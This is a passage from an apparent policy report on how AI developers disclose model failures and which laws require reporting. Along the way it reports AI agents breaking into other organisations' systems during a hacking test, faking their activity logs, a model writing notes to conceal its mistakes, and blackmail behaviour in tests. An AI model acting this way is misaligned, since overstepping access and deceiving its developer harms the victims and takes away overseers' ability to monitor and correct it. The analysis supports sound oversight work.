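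The wording would have spared OpenAI some of its own embarrassments, but it would have spared every other developer too, so it fits either a private or a shared incentive. Lehane added that OpenAI supported federal reporting of other serious incidents and was still working out which ones, so the California proposal was not its whole position.

The developers have often disagreed over state laws. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed the state's bill the next month. Fortune (2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, of the three-person non-profit Encode, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill. OpenAI said its legal demands were meant to find out who funded groups that sided with Elon Musk in his lawsuit against it.

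In 2026 Anthropic disagreed with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. By September OpenAI also supported independent audits in Massachusetts. Anthropic's own federal bill drew a backlash when it leaked in October, Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*.

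AI developers also split over the EU's code, which includes a commitment to report serious incidents. OpenAI says it was the first American company to sign. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The industry's clearest joint effort has been to press Congress to override state AI laws. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted such an override. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill that would override state laws for three years. OpenAI would accept an override of state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework is in place.

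A federal override of state AI laws could remove state reporting duties, especially if the federal law that replaced them was weaker. But companies that support an override may just want one set of rules instead of fifty. The Frontier Model Forum's preference for voluntary reporting of near misses is a better example of developers jointly seeking narrower reporting duties, though there is a respectable argument for that too.

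### Appeals to public trust in AI

Developers openly worry about how people see AI as a whole. Lehane wrote that a technical lead would matter little if people and governments didn't trust the technology enough to adopt it. Lehane was appealing to the whole industry's need for legitimacy, but did so to argue for stronger safeguards.

At other times companies have wanted to sound less alarming. Axios (2025) observed that the leading AI companies had moved from warning of dangers and asking for regulation to projecting confidence about growth and competition with China. In *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, Angelo (2026) reported that Lehane asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric in April 2026, after personal attacks on some of them. His request fits the shared incentive better, because he wanted the whole industry to speak differently. But it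 concerned how executives talk about AI, not whether companies should report their failures, and fear of violence alone could explain it.

Concern for the industry can also be a reason to record failures. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). A careful developer that accepted this argument would want its competitors' failures on record.

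### Why developers publish alarming results

Anthropic's blackmail tests made its own model look as bad as any competitor's. People have suggested at least four reasons why a company intent on protecting itself or its industry might still publish them.

One reason to disclose failures is that a reputation for safety attracts customers. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post that draws on conversations with current and former employees of AI companies, suggests that a developer could gain from being known as "the only safe lab", especially among corporate customers. The post calls its account of motives speculative, and points out that this reputation would also give a developer a reason to keep its best safety methods secret. A company might therefore publish a safety problem without publishing its solution. But customers who learn that a model is willing to blackmail people could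 also decide not to let it handle their email.

Others think large developers spread fear to win regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with freely available models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported exempting smaller companies from the California law. Lehane likewise wants frontier rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. These exemptions address the complaint about start-ups, but strict rules could still favour whichever large developer already complies with them.

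The developers say they are sincerely worried. In February 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI model to sell then, so marketing is a poor explanation for the statement. Sincere founders can still end up running companies that hide failures, and a general warning about future machines is less damaging to publish than a report of last month's failure.

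Openness may also help with recruitment. Amodei said in a 2024 interview that research into how AI models work internally had drawn people to Anthropic, and that he encouraged them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose it. Staff who join for such reasons may be quicker to object if their employer hides a failure, which would make exposure more likely.

All four reasons may apply at once. The first, second and fourth benefit the developer itself, so a developer that publishes alarming findings could still have a private incentive to hide other things.

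### Do real failures follow different rules?

When a developer tests whether its model will blackmail someone at an invented company, there is no victim who can sue. The developer also chooses when to publish the results and can describe the remedy alongside the problem. A real break-in involves another organisation, which may want compensation or call the police.

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says companies don't share incidents mainly because a court could order them to hand over their own records. McGregor notes that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending. Companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which contain some of the same information without calling anything a harm. Avoiding liability is a private incentive, and it applies far more to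 real failures than to experiments.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of problems with AI agents. More than half (285) were demonstrations by researchers or reports of security weaknesses, and only five of those involved real harm. The other 202 were attacks or failures in use, and 179 of those involved real harm. Many of the records came from outside researchers, so the totals don't show what developers prefer to publish.

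OpenAI's September disclosures give some support to the idea of a double standard. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that all six cases came from training and evaluation and involved unreleased models. The list left out the Medicare break-in. Real failures seem harder to disclose, but Anthropic showed that a developer can do it when it published three real break-ins within a week of finding them.

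Developers also leave some laboratory work unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work stayed internal. In the post *On closed-door AI safety research*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao said that most of the company's work on extreme risks was published, while Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled resistance to such work on several projects. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on some papers, and former researchers described particular caution about results that might make Google's own product, Gemini, look worse than its rivals. The post also acknowledges that lack of time probably explains most unpublished work.

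### Innocent reasons for delay

A company can't disclose a failure it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says that the company observed all six of its September cases within the previous six months. If that is exact, the case from October 2025 went unnoticed for about five months, and OpenAI could have reported it only during the remaining six months or so of the 11-month gap. A developer may also need weeks to work out what an agent took and whether other systems are still exposed.

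These explanations would be easier to test if developers published the dates they detected, confirmed and reported each failure. A delay caused by a difficult investigation should end when the investigation ends, and a delay meant to protect the victim should end when the repair is finished.

A company that stays silent on legal advice may still be protecting itself. Its lawyers may be stopping it from publishing something false or breaking a contract, but they may also advise silence because the truth would help a plaintiff. McGregor wants far more sharing, yet he advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. Caroline Jeanmaire of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, told Bloomberg Government that taking part in a reporting system could help a company show in court that it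 had acted reasonably, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thought reporting could invite lawsuits.

After the wiki story, OpenAI cited the lack of a standard, which outsiders had already noticed. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to say which AI incidents matter to investors. Their suggestions included systematic model failures and major outages.

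### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined filings from more than 7,000 companies and found that the proportion mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the warnings were generic.

Few company filings mention specific AI incidents. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) linked 307 entries in the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies and searched each company's main filings from the 12 months after each incident.

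| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence of it | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language covered both the technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The incidents that companies did disclose had mostly cost them money or led to formal legal action. Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and GM reported one of about $478 million from Cruise. The researchers couldn't detect a link between disclosure and the severity of the harm, but with only seven disclosures they would probably have missed all but a very large one.

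*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) used a larger sample and a more lenient test. It sorted risks into 24 types, matched 1,901 incidents to company filings from before and after each one, and checked whether the filings mentioned the same type of risk. For 950 incidents, the company mentioned that type neither before nor after. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%) themselves. AI models did most of the classification, though their classifications closely matched a human's on the samples the researchers checked.

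The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies tended to add risk warnings at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, rather than copying whichever company had gone first. This pattern doesn't require an agreement between companies, since each company's lawyers could have reacted separately to ChatGPT's release.

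Both studies suggest that companies write about failures that hurt them, as one would expect from a private incentive. But the law requires them to write about the same failures. The studies also do not show concealment, because the incidents were already in public databases. Chincholikar and Chawla state that their results do not imply that any company withheld information or broke the law.

The studies also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the centre of the 2026 incidents, because neither was yet publicly listed during the period studied. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

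### What incident databases miss

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a simple count of incidents in a database mixes together how often AI systems fail, how much people use them, and how likely anyone is to report a failure. Suppose one developer has 400 failures and outsiders hear about 10% of them, while another has 1,000 and outsiders hear about 1%. A database would list 40 failures for the first and 10 for the second, so the more secretive developer would look safer despite having more failures.

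Databases that rely on news reports are also more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow or widespread harm, so their totals are a minimum. The rise of almost 50% in the OECD's database between April and October 2025 could have come from more failures, more users or more journalists.

One company's disclosures can greatly change estimates of how often AI fails. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm in American users, or failed to discourage it. They estimated that there were two such conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Three of the 12 entries for 2025 summarised many cases at once, and one of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. That statement may account for much of the increase. A developer that publishes such figures can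 make AI as a whole suddenly look more dangerous, which gives its competitors a reason to prefer that the figures stay private.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two lists. If one list has 100 incidents, another has 50, and 25 appear on both, the first list seems to include half of all incidents, which suggests a total of about 200. This works only if an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. But AI databases often use the same news stories, and a well-hidden failure appears in none of them. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates from 17 kinds of source and warned that they could not tell from the overlap how many events nobody had disclosed or found.

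### How far the evidence separates the motives

Each company's incentive to protect itself explains the known delays better than a shared incentive to protect the industry. Google and Anthropic learned of similar break-ins in the same month and had much the same reason to fear a backlash against AI, yet Anthropic published seven weeks earlier. Most of that difference must come from something particular to each company, such as its culture, lawyers or commercial position. Developers have also tested, criticised and lobbied against one another, which a strong shared incentive to conceal failures would discourage.

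There is much less evidence against a weaker shared incentive to protect the industry. Concern for the industry could add to a company's own reasons for silence without anyone writing it down. It could also keep a developer quiet about a rival's failure that outsiders have not found. No public case yet shows what a developer does when it discovers such a failure.

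## Which AI failures must be reported, and which escape the rules?

Google took about seven weeks to confirm that its model had broken into three companies, but it probably violated no American law by waiting. Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script* that no federal law clearly requires AI developers to report such break-ins, and that no known case has clearly met the test for mandatory reporting under state law. California and the European Union (EU) have reporting laws in force, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027.

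### Four reporting laws

The three state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term the same way. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incidents", with its own definition.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From the start of 2027 | From the start of 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
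| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | A state agency | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

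The California State Assembly's briefing paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes SB 53 as covering developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. But the duty to report incidents under the California Legislature's *SB 53* applies to any "frontier developer", whatever its revenue, and members of the public can report incidents too. Only the larger companies must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally.

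California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue. New York's governor announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

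These rules do not guarantee that the public will hear about a failure. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the emergency office sends the governor and legislature a yearly summary that names no companies. In the EU, developers report to officials. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A developer could therefore comply fully in both places without its customers or competitors learning of the failure.

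The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, defines "undue delay" with specific deadlines. Constantin reports that it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm. OpenAI has signed the code.

### The Hugging Face breach under the state laws

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in search of answers to a hacking test, it was unclear whether the law required the company to report it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the state laws' definition to the breach. A critical safety incident must fall into one of four categories:

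1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. A catastrophe here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
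4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the first three categories don't apply. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the third category covers only a loss of control that injures someone.

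The breach falls in the fourth category only if it meets all of that category's conditions. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they got past its restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might instead have used every available means to finish the task without trying to hide it. More evidence came out the following month. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the research group METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to explain as anything except deception.

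The condition about testing also seems to be met. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well the models could hack inside a closed environment, not to find out whether they would deceive the company or attack a real target.

A lawyer could reasonably argue either way about the remaining condition, catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. An agent that can hack on its own is more dangerous than one that can't, but almost any improvement in AI could make some disaster more likely. The breach itself was far from causing 50 deaths. However, SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in this one.

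California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". He spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings about the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but neither statement explains which condition this breach failed to meet.

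The legislators may have had an incomplete picture, because their briefing paper described reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out the category for deception. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the breach.

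Some of OpenAI's other failures fit one part of the fourth category better than the attack on Hugging Face does, but fit another part less well. GPT-5.6 Sol's notes telling itself to conceal mistakes look much more like deception of the developer, and OpenAI hadn't set out to provoke them. But it would be difficult to show that concealing mistakes in a training exercise had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

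Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed.

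### The breach under EU law

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies this as a gap in the law, because the Article 55 duties begin when a company puts a model on the market.

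But the agents ran on more than one model. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. No court has decided whether that duty covers an internal test in which the company had switched off the released model's usual safeguards.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that OpenAI notified the EU anyway. OpenAI may have thought the law required this, or that reporting was safer than arguing about a definition with a regulator that could soon fine it. Under the code's five-day limit for security breaches, OpenAI would have had until about 25 July to report, since it says it linked its agents to the attack on 20 July.

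The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal questions to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Those with the most capable models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents about their break-ins, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

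By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the two companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission has not opened a formal investigation, though several articles, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), call this an investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open one that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

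If the Commission opens a case, it may be about risk assessment rather than late reporting. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such research. The Commission could win that case without establishing which failures a company has to report.

Formal questions can uncover events that a duty to report would miss. A company can be fined just for giving incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, so it can't leave out an event because its lawyers consider it too minor to be a "serious incident". If the answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office can demand access to the model, require the company to reduce the risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act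 Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the office has to know enough to ask, and it could not have asked about the Medicare portal in August, when only OpenAI knew about it.

### Companies judge their own cases

The company holds most of the facts needed to apply these definitions. To decide whether OpenAI had to report the breach, an official would need to know whether the agents had hidden their actions, what the test was for and how dangerous the models were. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to supply this kind of information, so it makes little sense to require a report only after someone has established the facts.

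The company is the first to decide whether a failure must be reported, and often the only one. Even an honest decision can be wrong, because the people making it have good reasons to prefer not to report. If they decide that a failure isn't reportable, nobody outside the company learns that the question came up.

A vague definition of a reportable failure also weakens the fine for hiding one. In the earlier example of five companies, the company with the failure lost 30 if it disclosed the failure and 85 if others exposed it, so it hid the failure when the chance of exposure was below 0.35. Suppose the law adds a fine of 20 for hiding a reportable failure. If the failure is certainly reportable, the company loses 105 when exposed, and the threshold falls to 0.29. If there is only a one-in-five chance that a court would call the failure reportable, the fine adds an average of 4 to the loss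 from exposure, and the threshold falls only to 0.34.

The federal rule on driverless cars leaves companies less to decide, because they don't have to work out whether the driving system was at fault before reporting a crash. A similar rule for AI might cover any case where a model gets into another organisation's computers without permission. The developer would still have to notice the break-in, but wouldn't have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe before reporting it.

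### Proposals for wider rules

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. Arnold and Llerena would require reports when a model escapes its developer's control or someone steals it, even if no harm follows. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or expose a safety or security failure. These changes would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably GPT-5.6 Sol's notes to itself.

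Testing and internal use matter because developers use their best models before anyone else can. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were more capable than anything OpenAI was selling and had fewer safeguards. A law that focuses on released models would cover models like these only once the company was already running more advanced ones.

The reports would also need more detail. Arnold and Llerena say current state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. They suggest asking how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, how quickly it told the victims, and whether it had seen anything similar before. The last question would have been awkward for OpenAI in July because it had missed warning signs.

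GovAI wants laws to specify which records a developer must keep. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching stored test runs, and a company that had deleted its logs could not have found or reported them. GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. No regulator could have established who was supposed to report some of the agents that Transluce found.

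Legislators are unlikely to get the definition of a reportable failure right the first time. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have a narrow power to adjust it by adding new kinds of failure and dropping familiar ones once there is little left to learn from them. They would also let agencies investigate after receiving a report. Companies may dislike obligations that can change without a vote, but clearer rules would spare them some guesswork.

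OpenAI has accepted part of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, whose predecessor it had opposed. OpenAI's proposed rule on notifying victims is narrower than what GovAI or Arnold and Llerena want.

### Objections to wider rules

Writing reports takes staff away from other work, sometimes in the middle of an emergency. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice at first and explain later, or report less urgent events at regular intervals. Paying lawyers to decide whether an event meets a four-part definition probably costs much more than writing a short notice, and a simpler trigger for reporting would save some of that money.

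Over-reporting is a more serious problem. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching billions of training and test runs. If one run in ten million broke its limits in some minor way, a billion runs would produce 100 reports, and a small state office might miss the important one. Gene therapy regulators faced a similar problem and narrowed their rules, which risked missing the early signs of a new danger. An AI law could require a line or two about most events and a full account of a few. It could also let companies count similar minor events together.

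Companies also worry that a full report might describe an unrepaired weakness, reveal how a model works or help a competitor. Arnold and Llerena accept that laws need clear rules on confidentiality, but point out that public discussion of the Hugging Face breach was useful, because academics, sceptics and employees of rival developers asked questions that officials might not have thought of. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine their reports and remove their names. But there are so few frontier developers that readers might still guess which company had reported a failure, as competitors often could in commercial spaceflight.

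Too much secrecy can also stop governments from learning from one another. Some state laws restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of their internal models, even though only the federal government may be equipped to handle a national security threat. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the EU share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so American officials might learn about an American company's failure from the EU.

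Reporting laws can punish the companies that look hardest for failures, because a developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more of them and have more to report. If the duty applies only to what a company learns in a risk assessment, the company can avoid it by assessing less, much as American environmental law encourages companies not to measure their pollution. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a minimum amount of testing from every company. That would help, but a careful company would still voluntarily test more than the minimum. GovAI also proposes trying out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

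Voluntary disclosure has the same problem. Anthropic published its break-ins quickly and now faces the same questions from the Commission as OpenAI. Google disclosed its own case much later, and none of the published accounts mentions an EU request to Google about it.

### What companies have promised

On 16 September, OpenAI announced deadlines for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin explain that any employee may flag a case, which the company's safety and alignment teams then assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation will take longer, and will generally be complex and involve other organisations.

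This leaves the most important cases without a firm deadline. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by Wednesday 12 August. A deadline of six business days would have fallen on 20 August, and one of 12 business days on 28 August, both well before OpenAI emailed Australia in September. But the break-in involved another organisation, so it would probably have gone on the slow track, as would the attack on Hugging Face. The two deadlines suit failures that happen entirely inside OpenAI, which outsiders are least likely to discover.

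There are sensible reasons for the slow track. A victim may need time to repair its systems, and OpenAI can't always choose the publication date alone. Its policy also allows it to delay details for security or legal reasons, and "legal reasons" could cover anything from a court order to fear of a lawsuit. Still, the company can issue a first notice before an investigation ends, and it seems to have learned from its delay in the Australian case. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

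OpenAI says it will favour disclosure even when it isn't sure that an incident matters, and employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can take it to senior managers. These promises are useful for the internal failures that no law covers. But OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, and no regulator can fine it for missing a deadline it set itself. Merken and Scarcella note that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, might act if a company misled customers by concealing known dangers. One late report probably wouldn't be nearly enough for the commission to act.

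At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. They mention no duty to disclose incidents and conclude that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Controls and audits could prevent some failures and reveal others to the auditors, but victims and the public would not necessarily find out.

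### Bills in Congress

Existing federal law happens to cover some AI failures. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule has applied to Anthropic since its share sale in November. But here too the company decides what is material, and a break-in that mattered a great deal to a small victim might not matter to the shareholders of a very large developer. Every state also requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal information, but the Medicare break-in apparently did not expose any.

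Merken and Scarcella described two proposals before Congress in September, one of which would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, including attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. This requirement would remove the main weakness of the state laws, although somebody would still have to decide whether a model was trying to evade oversight or had merely made a mistake.

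The other, in the Senate, would impose a "duty of care" on developers. The Secretary of Commerce could ask a company for evidence that it was taking reasonable precautions against harm. Like the EU's requests for information, this would let the government ask questions without waiting for a report from the company. It would help less with a failure the government had no reason to suspect.

A federal law could also replace the state ones. SB 53 already lets California's emergency office accept federal reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict. The bipartisan draft that would override state AI laws for three years is a greater threat to state reporting duties. If Congress passed it without an equivalent federal duty, the New York and Illinois laws might lapse almost as soon as they took effect.

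Neither proposal had become law by early December. Any bill that fails to pass before the present Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, which they won partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises.

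## What besides a legal duty brings hidden failures to light?

Reporting laws rely on companies to recognise their own failures, but hidden failures can also come out through confidential reporting, inspections by other companies, outside investigators and employees.

In the first example of the threshold rule, the company lost 30 if it disclosed the failure and 85 if the failure was exposed, so it hid the failure if q, the chance of exposure, was below 0.35. Reducing the loss from disclosure lowers that threshold, and making exposure more likely can raise q above it.

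### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 with FAA funding.

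A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member who makes or sees a mistake can report it to NASA. NASA's analysts may phone for details. They then remove the names and return the date-stamped slip that identifies the reporter. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards and add anonymised reports to a public database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish people unless they involve a crime or an accident. If it learns of a violation in another way, the pilot can produce the stamped slip. The FAA will then record the violation but impose no fine or suspension, if the pilot reported it within ten days and has had a clean record for the past five years. The EU's aviation law, in force since 2015, makes many reports compulsory.

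| | US: Aviation Safety Reporting System | EU: Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA | Employers and aviation authorities |
| Duty to report | None | For listed hazards, within 72 hours; employers then have another 72 hours to tell the authority |
| What the reporter gains | No fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation | No proceedings over an inadvertent violation that officials know of only from the report, and no punishment by the employer |
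| What the protection excludes | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and incompetence | Wilful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk |
| What the public sees | Anonymised reports | Yearly safety reviews |

NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Aviation workers evidently trust the reporting system, but it is hard to tell how many crashes the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. Since most reports are voluntary, a rise in reports about one hazard may only mean that more people have heard of that hazard.

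Several proposals would copy this system for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a voluntary, anonymised database alongside mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. It proposes housing the database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards but doesn't regulate AI companies. In 2023 the researcher Kris Shrishak proposed a similar scheme for near misses (included in Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues' collection of writing on AI incident reporting). A trusted third party would run the scheme, and companies that reported would get a receipt and limited immunity from fines.

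The FAA can promise not to take away a pilot's licence, which pilots fear losing, but this protection doesn't transfer easily to AI. AI engineers have no licence and are more likely to fear dismissal, so a regulator's promise would do little unless it also bound their employer, as European aviation law does.

Confidential reporting lowers the numerator of the threshold rule by reducing what disclosure costs the company and its industry. Suppose a confidential report costs the company 12 for repairs and causes spillover of only 2. The company then compares 14 with 85q, and the threshold falls from 0.35 to 0.16.

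The same channel can also reduce public disclosure. If q is 0.40, a company without a confidential channel would lose 34 on average by hiding the failure and 30 by disclosing it, so it would disclose. With the channel, it would report confidentially instead and lose only 14. Competitors may then learn about the fault, but the hospitals that lease the company's robots are not told. A confidential scheme therefore needs a separate duty to warn people in danger.

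Companies may also stay away from a voluntary scheme, as commercial spaceflight companies did from the FAA's in 2010. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a report on an attack against an AI agent should contain. Their answers included the agent's memory, its permissions and the tools it used. The experts also warned that such reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself, which would give AI companies an extra reason to hesitate.

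### Peer review in nuclear power and chemicals

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but realised their mistake in time. The lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. In March 1979 they made the same mistake, and part of the reactor's core melted.

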